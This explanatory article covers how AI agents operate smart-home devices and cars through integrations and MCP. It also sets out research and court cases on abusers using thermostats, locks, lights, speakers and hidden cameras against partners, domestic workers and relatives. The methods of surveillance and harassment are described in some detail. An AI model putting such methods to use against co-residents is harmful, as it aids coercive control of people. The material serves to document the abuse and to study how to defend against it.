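# AI agents and the use of connected homes and cars against the people who live with them

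## How an AI agent operates locks, heating, cameras and cars

A connected home, or smart home, has some equipment, such as door locks, thermostats, lights, cameras, speakers or blinds, that people can operate over a network as well as by hand. The people who live there usually do this from a phone app or by talking to a smart speaker. Many cars also have an app that can lock the doors or warm the cabin from a distance. By late 2026, people could also tell a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, what they wanted and let it operate the devices. A language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools is called an agent. In a home, those tools operate the devices.

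People with every right to be in the house have also misused the same equipment. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of digital tools to monitor, harass, threaten or control another person. It can form part of coercive control, a sustained pattern of behaviour that takes away a person's freedom of action through fear, surveillance, isolation or rules. Turning off the heating in someone's bedroom may well be part of coercive control if it happens whenever they displease somebody, but a single instance is not coercive control.

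The requester is the person whose instruction the agent carries out. A co-resident is anyone who lives in the home or depends on the car and did not give the instruction, such as a partner, child, relative, housemate or live-in worker.

### From a sentence to a colder room

When someone tells an agent to "make the bedroom cooler tonight", the model produces text. If it is the right kind of text, other software turns it into a command the thermostat can follow. That software is called an integration, and it lets one service or agent read and operate another company's devices. Somebody in the household set it up earlier by signing in with an account.

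Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration* describes how Hermes, an agent that people run on their own computers, connects to Home Assistant, software that controls devices from many makers through one panel. The agent gets four tools: one lists the devices in the home, one reads the state of a single device, one lists the actions a type of device accepts, and one carries out an action.

The request does not name a device or a temperature, and "tonight" could mean now or at eleven. The model can identify the device by listing the heating devices in the bedroom, then read the thermostat's state, which includes its current target and the time of the last change. If the target is 21°C, nothing in the request makes 18 a better choice than 19, so the model has to pick a plausible number or ask. Commercial assistants make the same kind of guess. Amazon's *Alexa+ expands to Samsung TVs, BMW cars,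 and more in 2026* describes the assistant adjusting the thermostat when a user says "it feels too cold".

The agent then sends a tool call, which is a structured command. In the Hermes integration, the call has fields for the kind of device, the action, the thermostat's name and extra values such as the number 18. It has no fields for the reason behind the action or who is in the room.

The checks on a call depend on its route. Many newer integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A service that adopts MCP runs a server that publishes its tools in a common format, and any AI app that supports the format can call them. A lighting company therefore doesn't have to write separate software for every model. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* lists Google, OpenAI and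 Microsoft as supporters of the standard, and reports experts' warnings about security flaws, including the lack of enforced authentication.

Home Assistant also has an MCP server, and Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes the checks on it. Whoever connects the AI app must log in. The server then offers two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" reads and operates only the devices that the household has opened to voice assistants. "Home Assistant" reads every device, log and history and can perform any action, but it works only for an administrator account, which can add or remove users, change permissions and see a device's history. By default, a new connection offers both sets and requires an administrator's login. A read-only option is off by default. On the app's side, Claude asks permission before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool.

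Hermes uses a long-lived access token instead, and its plugin blocks a short list of actions, such as running commands on the host computer. The list protects the computer and doesn't cover heating or doors. With either method, the system can check whether the account may change the thermostat, but not whose bedroom the thermostat controls.

The call passes, the thermostat sets its target to 18°C, and the heating stays off until the room has cooled. If the thermostat has a dial, someone in the room can still turn it back up. This is a manual override, a physical way for a person on the spot to undo or block a remote command. Meanwhile, the thermostat reports its new state to the platform. Companies care about this step because an error in the report carries into every later step, and Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home* tells developers that state is accurate only if changes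 are reported promptly. The agent reads the result and tells the requester that the bedroom is now set to 18°C.

The device's history may keep a trace of the change. Platforms differ in whether that history amounts to an audit log, a lasting record of who changed what, when, and through which account or agent.

### Commands, stored rules and agents that act unprompted

The example asks for the change "tonight", but the tool call above changes the target at once. To make the change at eleven, the agent would usually use an automation, which is a stored rule that acts whenever its condition holds, without a new command.

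People used to build these rules by picking triggers and actions from menus, and many owners never bothered. Most of that work is no longer necessary. In June 2026 Athom, the maker of the Homey smart-home system, put Homey inside ChatGPT. Users link their account with one click and describe what they want, and ChatGPT writes or edits the automation, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT just made managing your Homey smart home a whole lot easier* (2026). Wilmot (2026) reported in *Homey's latest update lets ChatGPT build your smart home for you* that ChatGPT can also operate devices and start existing automations. ChatGPT also has its own scheduled tasks, which can run once, repeat on a schedule, or start when an event occurs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

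An automation keeps running after the conversation that created it. Changing "cooler tonight" to "cooler every night" creates a rule that can run for months, and perhaps only the person sleeping there will think about it again.

Unlike a rule, an agent that acts on events may not do the same thing each time. The Hermes integration can pass changes in the home to the model as messages, but only from devices the owner has chosen to watch. By default, there are none. In Nous Research's example, a sensor reports that the front door has opened, and the agent checks the sensor, turns on the hallway lights and sends a notification without anyone asking it to at that moment. Such events have no human sender, according to the documentation, and the plugin treats them all as authorised.

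Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* similarly contrasts a conventional bedtime routine with an agent. The routine locks the doors, adjusts the thermostat and turns off the lights, in that order, every night. An agent could first check what is still on, or whether anything odd happened that day, and then work out what needs doing. This is more useful to the person who asks for it, but harder for a co-resident to predict because there is no fixed rule to learn.

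### What was on sale or in use in late 2026

The most familiar products are the assistants that Amazon and Google build for their own speakers. Alexa+, Amazon's language-model version of Alexa, began working with more brands in July 2026, including Yale Home (locks), Tapo and Eufy (cameras, among other things), Bosch, Whirlpool and iRobot. Wilmot reports in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that customers can describe what they want and leave Alexa+ to find the device and the feature. Kumari reports in *Amazon unveils five new Alexa-powered Echo devices for home* that, among the autumn 2026 speakers, the new Echo Dot contains a hub for lights, locks and thermostats, and one Echo Studio model has a camera that lets the owner check a room from the Alexa app while away. The largest display marks the home's lights, locks, thermostats and cameras on a map.

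Google's counterpart is Gemini for Home, which works with the devices a household has added to Google Home. These can include Google's own Nest thermostats, cameras and doorbells, as well as other makers' products that support Matter, an industry standard that lets devices from different brands work together. In its latest update, Google announced an expansion of the assistant to six more countries, including India and Brazil. Camera alerts on the most expensive subscription now describe sounds, such as breaking glass, as well as movement.

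On 16 September 2026 Google released Home MCP, a server that lets other companies' agents work with Google Home. Until then, choosing Google Home largely meant choosing Google's assistant. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) lists Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's own Antigravity as clients, and describes access to every device in the home and to the home's event history. In one of Google's examples, a parent asks what the children did when they got home and receives the video clips. Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent can produce "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

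Home MCP has a safety limit, a rule that blocks a dangerous device state whoever asks for it. No outside agent may unlock a door. According to Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026), the ban also covers other sensitive actions, and the user can withdraw an agent's access at any time. An agent can still say whether the house is locked. The newsletter AI Central's *Agents At The Door* adds that outside agents cannot yet create automations through the server, and that data on familiar faces needs separate authorisation from a household manager. Early access covers only American subscribers to the $20-a-month tier, and setup involves a developer account and credentials, so Home MCP was not a mass-market product in its first months.

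Other manufacturers are also connecting their products to outside AI models. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Nanoleaf will soon let you control your smart lights with ChatGPT* that Nanoleaf opened its lights to ChatGPT and Claude at the end of September. In South Korea, 류 (2026) reported in *외부 AI에 문 여는 스마트홈…제미나이가 펫 돌보고, 챗GPT가 가전 제어* that Samsung and LG have begun connecting models such as Gemini and ChatGPT to their home platforms, which reach household appliances and, in Samsung's case, a pet-care service. Home Assistant has the widest reach of the systems described here because an administrator's connection extends to everything the household has connected to it, regardless of brand.

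Some people run their own agent, such as OpenClaw or Hermes, which they install on a home computer or a rented server and connect to whatever they like. The devices it can reach depend on the platform they connect it to. Through the Home Assistant plugin, Hermes operates lights, switches, heating, fans, blinds and media players, and the documentation also shows it reading the state of locks and alarms. Leymarie, in *I Let the OpenClaw AI Control My Smart Home*, connected OpenClaw to a real house through Gladys Assistant, the home-automation software he founded. He called the result impressive, but he kept the agent on an isolated machine and advised against installing it on the Gladys server, citing OpenClaw's immaturity and criticism of its security.

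Personal agents are the newest kind of agent that can operate home devices, though this is not their main purpose. OpenAI introduced one, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that a Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. When it has no task, a Dot continues to research in the background, but *OpenAI’s Dots explained* (The Indian Express) says that in this mode it can only read, and cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found that his Dot could use the plugins he had already connected to ChatGPT, once he gave permission. Homey and Home Assistant both connect to ChatGPT, so it is reasonable to infer that a Dot could reach the same locks and thermostats.

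Meta's agent, Muse, can reach household devices more directly. According to Engadget's *Meta wants people to build their own Muse gadgets, too* (2026), in October 2026 Meta made 5,000 units of the Muse Home Link, a small USB-powered gadget that puts the agent on the home network, where it can communicate with televisions, speakers and other devices that offer a web connection. Integrations already cover Philips Hue lights, Sonos speakers, Apple TV, Samsung televisions and Google Nest. Finance.ua's *Meta відкрила код інструментів для Muse* also reports Meta's advice not to depend on them for home security, emergencies or health.

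### Cars

Carmakers have built language models into cars, where they respond to the people inside. BMW's iX3 has an assistant, based on Alexa+ technology, that operates vehicle functions. In Amazon's example, a passenger mentions feeling chilly and the car warms up. Tesla's cars carry Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, which in 2025 could only answer questions. *Grok Илона Маска получил еще больше контроля над Tesla* (2026) describes a demonstration after the summer 2026 update in which a driver used one sentence to fold the mirrors, set the wipers to full speed, bring the cabin to about 18°C and open the glovebox. Infobae's *Autos de Tesla ya tienen el asistente Grok* (2026) reports that drivers can also use Grok Bot to read their email and calendar and book a table. Grok Bot gives a person in the car access to their accounts, but does not by itself give an agent elsewhere access to the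 car.

General-purpose agents can also operate a car from outside if somebody has built the connection. Tom's Hardware's *32-year-old 1994 Jeep Cherokee transformed into an AI-controlled car* describes how a hobbyist, Muhammad Zulali, wired his old Jeep to an MCP server. ChatGPT can now start it and run the wipers, and the new electronics also control the windows and lights. The car accepts instructions only from sources that hold the right private key. Few owners will rewire their cars, but this may not be necessary. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that Muse can write its own connection to any service with a public programming interface, which could include a carmaker's remote-control service. Even if the agent could connect, its access would depend on what the manufacturer allows.

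In all these products, the agent takes instructions from the requester and reports back to the requester. Often the requester is also the person in the bedroom or the car, and nobody else is affected. But the thermostat receives the same command to cool the bedroom to 18°C when the requester is in another city and a partner is asleep in the room. The partner is the one who gets cold, and may not know that an agent is involved, which raises the question of what, if anything, protects them.

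## What has been done to people through devices in their own homes

People were remotely changing the temperature in someone else's home well before an AI agent could do it for them. They used phone apps, old passwords and devices they had installed themselves. None of the accounts below mentions an agent, but agents can now operate most of the same equipment.

Much of the detail comes from three investigations. One is *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, a 2018 New York Times article by Bowles based on more than 30 interviews with victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. The people who described harassment in their own homes were all women, many from wealthy areas. They withheld their names, but lawyers and domestic violence workers who had handled their cases corroborated their accounts.

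The other two are academic studies from 2023. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed 20 people in the United States, mainly white women in the Midwest. Three had lived through this kind of abuse, and 17 were advocates who support victims during and after it, so most of the accounts are second-hand. The participants described 39 instances, each a combination of one victim, one device and one type of abuse, so a single household could account for several.

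In the second study, *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues ran 25,000 Google searches in October 2021 and collected about 70,000 web pages. After filtering, they read 320 pages and judged 162 relevant. These described 32 types of device that people had used, or could use, to spy on or harass someone. The researchers included a method if it was plausible, and did not test devices or check whether the stories were true.

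### Locks and door codes

One woman in Bowles's article had a digital lock on her front door whose code changed every day, and she could not work out why. An advocate in the interview study described an abuser who changed the code on a smart lock the couple had shared, locking the other person out of their own home.

In both cases someone sets a new code, but the effects are quite different. A person locked out by a new code will probably guess who changed it, while a person whose code keeps changing may blame the lock or her own memory. One web page that Stephenson and colleagues read includes a warning that an abuser could change a door code, persuade a partner that she has forgotten it, and change it again the next day. This is a form of gaslighting, making someone doubt their own memory or perception. The page describes this only as a possibility, but it is close to what the woman told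 Bowles.

The researchers also warn that someone with access to a smart lock could lock a person in, but they report no case of this. In the cases of restriction they do report, abusers kept people out or cut them off. In the interviews, one abuser changed the Wi-Fi password so that the other person had no internet, and another disconnected a person's devices to stop them from seeking help.

### Heating and cooling

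Another woman in Bowles's article turned on her air conditioner, and it shut off without her touching it. New arrivals told Graciela Rodriguez, who ran an emergency shelter in San Rafael, California, about thermostats suddenly jumping to 100°F (about 38°C). Rodriguez said of the arrivals, "After they spend a few days here, they realise they were being abused."

Even someone who is sure of the cause may be unable to prove it. One advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her with a smart thermostat. She had no proof that it was him, and the advocate could only ask, "But who else has that control?" In another case, the temperature changes also raised the victim's energy bill.

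The web study includes a forum post about a woman whose ex-partner had moved out of her house but could still control her thermostat because she had not removed the ex's access. Stephenson and colleagues treat this as a threat to physical safety, since someone with that access can make a home too cold or too hot to live in.

In some homes the thermostat is only one of the things under one person's control. A doctor in Silicon Valley told Bowles about her husband, an engineer: "He controls the thermostat. He controls the lights. He controls the music." She did not fully understand the system or know how to take him off the accounts. She was planning to leave, and to pull the thermostat out of the wall. (Why people in her position often cannot just switch everything off is a matter for the next section.)

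### Lights

The clearest effect of tampering with lights is lost sleep. In one of the 39 instances, flickering smart lights kept the victim awake. Several pages in the web study describe the same woman, whose former partner blared music, flickered the lights and turned the television on and off during the night. He could do this because he had set up the system when he lived there. The web study counts pages, so its numbers may include a well-known incident like this one more than once.

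Advocates rarely saw a case that was only about lights. One thought a client would have faced far fewer obstacles if the lights had been her only problem, because she could have changed the Wi-Fi or removed the abuser's access. But people in this position may also be looking for somewhere to live, fighting for custody of their children or trying to stay physically safe, so fixing the lights becomes a low priority.

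In *Lessons from the Frontline*, Brodie describes the same thing in Britain, where she leads training in the technology team at Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity. She says perpetrators routinely use smart bulbs, hidden cameras and voice assistants to exert control. Survivors often tell the team that they feel "paranoid" or "uneasy" at home but cannot say how the abuser is doing it.

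### Speakers and doorbells

Someone can use a speaker or a doorbell to disturb the people in a home and to listen to them. A woman in Bowles's article kept hearing her doorbell ring when nobody was there, and shelter residents described speakers that suddenly blasted music. In the web study, a man remotely accessed his ex-boyfriend's video doorbell, watched him through it and rang it in the middle of the night.

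Some abusers use the devices openly. One woman watched her ex-partner through his security cameras, then shouted through the Amazon speaker in his house, telling his new girlfriend to leave. Participants in the interview study had heard of abusers who changed the background picture on smart displays and televisions to nude photographs of the victim. Acts like these give victims little reason to doubt themselves, but they humiliate them and show that the abuser still has access to their devices.

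Abusers can also listen through devices, which is less obvious. In one case described in an interview, an abuser learned from a smart speaker when the victim would be at the grocery store, and confronted them there. Fourteen pages in the web study raise concerns about Drop In, an intercom feature on Amazon's devices that connects a call without anyone answering. The device chimes and shows a green light, but a person in another room may miss both.

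Doorbells also let people watch who comes and goes. One of the three survivors Stephenson and colleagues interviewed had a partner who said he did not have the video doorbell on his phone. The survivor believed him, but later went through the settings and found his phone on the list of authorised devices.

The range of devices used for abuse keeps growing. Speakers at a conference in London in May 2026 said that people had used fridges with cameras and AI to track what their partners ate, according to LBC's *Smart fridges, glasses and Bluetooth speakers used to abuse women*. In Australia, frontline services have reported abusers monitoring victims through the cameras in cat feeders, according to Crivellaro's *Smart cars being weaponised in domestic violence cases, warns eSafety Commission*.

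### Cameras and microphones

In all this evidence, spying is much more common than interference with the heating or the lights. Thirteen of the 20 people in the interview study mentioned hidden cameras, and 11 mentioned spying through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about. Seven mentioned any kind of disruption to the home, and two mentioned restricted access. In the web study, 94 of the 162 pages dealt with video surveillance. Some of the difference may come from what people can notice, because someone can find a hidden camera and show it to the police, while a cold room leaves no such object.

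The best documented case comes from England. Ross Cairns, an electronics expert, and his wife Catherine lived near Manchester in a house where a tablet on the kitchen wall controlled the alarm, lighting and heating. Ross held the administrator account, and Catherine used the tablet mainly for the lights. They separated in 2016, and he moved in with his mother in the next town.

In August 2017 Catherine stood in her kitchen and told her mother that she no longer loved her partner. She later testified that he was soon in the house, repeating the conversation to her. VICE reports in *How Abusers Are Exploiting Smart Home Devices* that he later admitted to listening through the smart home system with an app on his phone. In court he said that he had connected only to change the lights or the television volume. Magistrates convicted him of stalking and harassment in May 2018. He won his appeal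 against the stalking conviction but not the harassment conviction, and he was barred from contacting her for three years.

Devices that don't record pictures or sound can also show where a person is. Abusers in the interview study used notifications from garage doors, alarm systems and motion-activated lights to work out when someone left or came home. One survivor who lived with all of these, as well as cameras, said "it's the equivalent of feeling like you're in jail". The feeling came from knowing that every trip through the door would show up on somebody else's phone.

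People may not know they are being watched through a hidden device until they find it. Refuge (2025) describes how Lynda found a tiny camera on the soundbar during a deep clean and another inside a light switch. When she confronted her partner, he told her they weren't cameras. He also used to turn up when she was out having coffee with her mother, although she hadn't told him where she was. She was frightened, and said it no longer felt like her real life.

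Prosecutors have described several more cases. A Scottish court jailed a man named Querns for 27 months after police found four listening devices in the wall sockets of his ex-partner's home. Sound above a certain level, a call or a text message would activate them, according to COPFS's *Domestic abuser jailed after hiding listening devices in ex-partner's home*. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, describes how Andrew Georgiou hid cameras in the home he shared with his wife, Carol, read her diary and put a tracker on her car in the months before he murdered her. After the murder, he removed the cameras from the app on his phone.

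The effects can last for years after the camera is gone. In August 2026 an English court jailed Janek Pasnicki for three years for coercive and controlling behaviour that had lasted more than five years. He had isolated the victim from her family, made her give up her job and installed a video camera in her home. He also put paper against the doors to check whether she had gone out. She told the court that she still explains simple things in far more detail than necessary, because for years he never believed her. UKNIP's *One of the worst examples of coercive and controlling behaviour* (2026) does not state whether the camera had an internet connection.

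### The four abuse vectors

Stephenson and colleagues sort these cases into four patterns, which they call abuse vectors, by asking up to three questions.

The researchers first ask whether the victim knows that the device is there and where it is. If not, the case is Covert Spying. If the victim does know, they ask whether the abuser is an owner, meaning that the device belongs to the abuser or to the home the abuser lives in. If the abuser is not an owner, the case is Unauthorized Access. If the abuser is an owner, they ask whether the abuser is using the device's main function, which they define as one the device would be useless without. Capturing video is a main function of a security camera, but reporting location is not a main function of headphones, because they can still play music without it.

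| Abuse vector | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covert Spying | The victim does not know about the device, or does not know where it is | Microphones in an ex-partner's wall sockets |
| Unauthorized Access | The victim knows about the device, but the abuser should no longer be able to use it | An ex who has moved out and still changes the thermostat |
| Repurposing | An owner uses a secondary function of a device that the victim knows about | Eavesdropping through a speaker's intercom feature |
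| Intended Use | An owner uses the main function of a device that the victim knows about | Turning the heating down too far on a shared thermostat |

Intended Use is the only vector whose definition requires a device to be doing its main job. The thermostat in the second row and a microphone sold for spying also work as their makers intended, but removing the ex's account would end the thermostat harassment, and a good detector would find the microphone. In a case of Intended Use, the abuser is entitled to use the thermostat and the thermostat is supposed to change the temperature, so there is no intruder to remove and no odd feature to redesign. The researchers consider this the hardest vector to deal with, and they found plenty of examples.

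The Cairns case does not fit neatly into one category. Ross no longer lived in the house, so under the researchers' definition this was Unauthorized Access, but he was also listening through a device that his wife used as a light switch, which looks like Repurposing. A spokesperson for the system's maker told VICE that Ross seemed to have used it "as normal" and that there did not appear to have been a breach. This was true from the company's side, since he still had the administrator account. Whether such access is authorised depends on whether the test is the account's permissions or the consent of the person living in the house. A login check like those that agents pass today would also have let him in.

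### How common it is

Nobody has a good count of how many people have been harmed through devices in their own homes. Bowles found no group or individual tracking the problem in 2018, and the figures published since then cover much more than home devices.

The charity Refuge has a specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* reports that the team received 829 referrals in 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024. Refuge later published figures by financial year, with 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up 78% from 542 the year before. The 829 and 967 totals both include April to December 2025, so adding them would count many people twice.

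The team's work includes phones, deepfakes, smartwatches and control over bank accounts. Of the 967 referrals, 414 involved some economic abuse, such as a partner forcing someone into a car loan, up from 198 of 542 the year before. Without these cases, referrals still rose by 61%, from 344 to 553. This subtraction is crude, because a partner who controls someone's money may well control the thermostat too. Refuge has not published a separate figure for locks, heating or lights. It did report in late 2025 that most cases now included concerns about hidden cameras or microphones, though a concern does not mean that anyone found a device.

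Even a perfect breakdown would not show what share of all people experience this abuse. A referral happens only if someone suspects the technology, reaches a service, and meets a caseworker who asks the right question. Leonie Tanczer, who researches gender and connected devices at University College London, told VICE that only one question on the standard British risk checklist referred to technology, and only indirectly, and that a caseworker could easily pass over it. Refuge set up its team in 2017 as the only one of its kind in England. As more services learn about the team, they will refer more people to it, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

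The numbers could equally be too low. Emma Pickering, head of technology-facilitated abuse and economic empowerment at Refuge, says in Forensic Focus that almost every survivor the charity supports has experienced some form of this abuse. The specialist team therefore sees only some of them, often those in the most danger. Brodie reports that 56% of the team's referrals in 2025 were at high risk. More people are asking for this kind of help, but the figures cannot show how much of the increase is due to new abuse.

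Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who never asked for help. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults. In it, 51% had at some time experienced some form of technology-facilitated abuse, and 37% of those said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or about 19% of all adults. The definition is broad and includes a lot of abuse that doesn't involve home devices.

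The regulator also cites a study of women who had already reported coercive control, in which 42% had a partner who had abused or threatened them online or used technology to control or stalk them. That figure does not apply to women in general. eSafety adds that existing surveys tend to cover single incidents and so miss the pattern that defines coercive control, and it thinks the real rate is probably higher than the data indicate.

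eSafety's own survey measured attitudes. According to eSafety's *Track, harass, repeat*, 23.3% of 2,046 Australian adults thought it reasonable to expect to have a partner's passwords or codes. eSafety's *Youth support for tracking apps raises red flag for coercive control* reports that 13.6% thought the same about tracking a partner whenever they wanted, rising to 18.6% among people aged 18 to 24. Someone can hold these views and never act on them. They do suggest that a fair number of people would not see a shared door code or a location history as a warning sign.

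### Nannies, children, relatives and housemates

Partners are the targets in most of the evidence. In the web study, they were targets in 118 of the relevant pages, compared with 20 for family members, 16 for housemates and eight for hired workers such as nannies and maids. Some pages named more than one type of target.

Domestic workers are the best documented of the other groups. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 of them in the UK. One, a live-in nanny from the Philippines, described an earlier job in which her employers had cameras all over the house, including in her bedroom. Her contract had not mentioned the cameras. She saw her employer slap a colleague who had been caught on camera using her phone, and then demand to check it. When the employer demanded the nanny's phone too, she handed it over at once. She said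 she had PTSD and would not work in a house with cameras again.

Several workers found cameras that analyze their footage harder to live with than ordinary ones. Live-in workers worried that employers would use alerts about crying or movement to judge how quickly they responded. One participant was holding a crying baby when a camera that could detect crying and movement turned to point straight at her. She had also found a previous worker's name still stored on the family's smart speaker, and wondered what information about her it would keep after she left.

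Refusing was difficult for the migrant workers, some of whom feared that objecting would cost them their job or visa, or that an agency would blacklist them. This dependence is different from that in a marriage, but in both cases the person on camera has little say in where the camera goes.

Not everyone minded the cameras. One participant, who worked for a government official in a house with more than 20 of them, felt "100% secure", and another thought footage could settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened. He and colleagues relied on the workers' accounts and did not inspect any devices or interview employers. The study is good evidence of what this monitoring can be like. It does not show how many households do it, because the researchers recruited only people who regularly encountered AI-driven devices at work and at home.

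Children appear in these accounts mostly as a way to reach a parent, or as people whom adults think it normal to monitor. The charity Refuge says in *What is technology-facilitated abuse?* that abusive ex-partners often insist on giving children devices under contact arrangements, then use the devices for monitoring. Refuge has also seen abusers break into children's games consoles to find out where a child is. Some employers in the domestic-worker study asked nannies to check what children, mostly aged six to 12, had said to the smart speaker. One nanny felt this intruded on the child as well as on her.

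There is much less evidence about housemates and older relatives. One man in the web study put an Amazon speaker in a shared living room and linked it to his own account. His housemates discovered that they could see his calendar and reminders, and gave the speaker commands to annoy him. The owner became the target because anyone in the room could give the speaker commands. One domestic worker had installed a camera in a parent's home to help care for them. The worker kept it away from private spaces, and it mostly stayed on standby until it detected someone. These limits seem considerate, though the researchers did not interview the parent.

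Another participant in the same study lived with cameras that their father had bought. Only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. The participant explained that their father saw himself as the head of the family and so believed he should control the cameras.

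## How one resident comes to control devices that others live with

The father who alone could manage his family's recordings had also bought the cameras. The person who controls a device is usually the one who bought it, installed it and created its account, because the account makes that person the administrator. Everyone else in the home has whatever access the administrator gives them, which may be none.

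One resident often gains control without anyone planning it, because that person likes setting things up and the others are glad to leave it to them. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) cites a study by Geeng and Roesner from the same year, which found that the more technically skilled people in shared homes could do more with the devices, knew more about what the other residents were doing, and could stop others from using a device. Sometimes an installer does this unintentionally, and the rest of the household can no longer use a thermostat that anyone could once have adjusted by hand.

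### Who can do what on three platforms

Each Home Assistant system has only one owner account, which the software creates when someone first starts it. According to Home Assistant's *People and user configuration*, the other accounts are either administrators or ordinary users. Administrators can change settings and manage users, but they cannot delete the owner's account. Home Assistant tells ordinary users who forget their password to ask the owner for a new one.

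Home Assistant also lets an administrator track a household member's phone, show that person on a map and trigger automations when they come or go, all without giving them a login. The documentation suggests this for children. An administrator can also delete someone's login and keep tracking them.

In Google Home, the person who creates the home invites others as Admins or Members. Google recommends the Admin role for "trusted partners". An Admin can remove anyone, including the person who invited them. A Member can operate devices and watch live camera video, but needs an Admin's permission to change settings or to see past recordings and the lock history.

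Apple's *Share control of your home* distinguishes the owner from Residents and Guests. The owner can switch remote control on or off for each person they invite. A second switch lets that person add and remove accessories, automations and other users.

| | Google Home | Apple Home | Home Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most power | Any Admin | The owner | The owner (only one per system) |
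| Who can add or remove people | Admins, who can also remove each other | The owner, and anyone the owner allows to add and edit accessories | Administrators, though nobody can delete the owner account |
| What everyone else can do | Operate devices and watch live video; settings and history need permission | Residents can operate all accessories; Guests can use certain doors, locks and security devices, on a schedule and only while at the home | Operate the home, but not change its settings |

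Other platforms also commonly give one account the highest level of access. Tuya's *What are the differences between the Custom Role, Common Member, Administrator* describes a platform where each home has one Home Owner, who appoints the administrators.

Google lets both partners be Admins, which looks fairer, but either can end that equality by removing the other. The Admin role also doesn't show who set up which device. If someone leaves a Google home, the people who remain lose access to the thermostats, locks and cameras that person had set up.

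These accounts stay the same when a couple separates. The person who moves out can still turn the heating down from a new address until someone with permission to remove them does so, and removal doesn't always end their access. On Apple's platform, for example, someone the owner has removed may still be able to operate a device through its manufacturer's app.

### Why a password does not keep this person out

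Passwords, login codes and software updates protect a home against strangers. In most of the cases in the last section, the person doing the harm already had a working login.

In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", where UI stands for user interface, the screens and buttons through which people operate a product. They held 11 focus groups in New York City with 39 women who had survived abuse by a partner, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. In much of the abuse they heard about, the abuser logged in as any customer would and used the features on the screen, without any hacking.

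The participants talked mainly about phones and online accounts, but the methods abusers used to get access would work equally well with a thermostat. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan. Twenty-eight said victims had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good.

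Stronger security can make things worse for the victim. Some abusers took over a victim's account and then turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a code as well as a password. One case manager described a woman who could not get her account back because the codes went to a phone number her abuser controlled.

This also helps explain why the doctor in Silicon Valley could not simply switch everything off. Even if she had known how to take her husband off the accounts, she might have needed an administrator's login. Pulling the thermostat out of the wall, as she planned to, works better for someone who is leaving. Someone who is staying may lose the heating, and the other person will notice. Professionals in the New York study often advised survivors to buy a new device that the abuser did not own, but some survivors had no money of their own. Freed and colleagues also warn that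 cutting off an abuser's access can provoke worse violence.

Security researchers were slow to consider this kind of attacker. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) cites a review of 44 papers on smart-home security, none of which had considered violence by a partner.

### What people want for their own households

For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of 22 smart-home capabilities, such as turning a camera on or off, or adding a new user, and decided whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a teenager, a child of elementary-school age, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

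People drew finer distinctions than most products did at the time. They were much more willing to let others play music through a voice assistant than order things through the same device. They were also more likely to give some access to live video to a babysitter than to a visiting relative, because it could help the babysitter look after the child.

Averaged over all 22 capabilities, 93.5% of respondents would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour. They most often explained that they trusted their spouse completely and that married people should be equal. For administrative powers, such as adding users and connecting new devices, the figure for a spouse was 89.7%.

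By contrast, only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete a smart lock's log, and more than three quarters would never let any of the other five do so. Only about 19 people answered for each capability, so 68.4% means roughly 13 people and is not a precise estimate. But it does suggest that people thought even a trusted partner should not erase a record of who had come and gone.

Many participants also did not want anyone outside the house to operate certain devices, except the owner or the owner's spouse. In the abuse cases, the person operating the devices from outside often was, or had been, the owner or the owner's spouse. The survey asked participants to set rules for others as if they ran the home, and their answers might have been quite different if it had asked what rules they would want when someone else ran it.

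To test some of these ideas, Zeng and Roesner built a control app and had seven households around Seattle use it for a month. The app could stop a person from operating a device when they were away from home. It could also let someone ask for permission instead of locking them out, and it notified residents of activity in the home. Some households got on well enough not to need the restrictions. Adding more options also made the app harder to use, which could put off the people with the least interest in technology.

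The researchers deliberately excluded abusive homes from the study, and its results don't carry over to them because only administrators could change the app's rules. A ban on remote control might remind a considerate administrator to leave the lights alone while someone else was in the room, but an abusive administrator could lift the ban.

### Designing and testing for abuse

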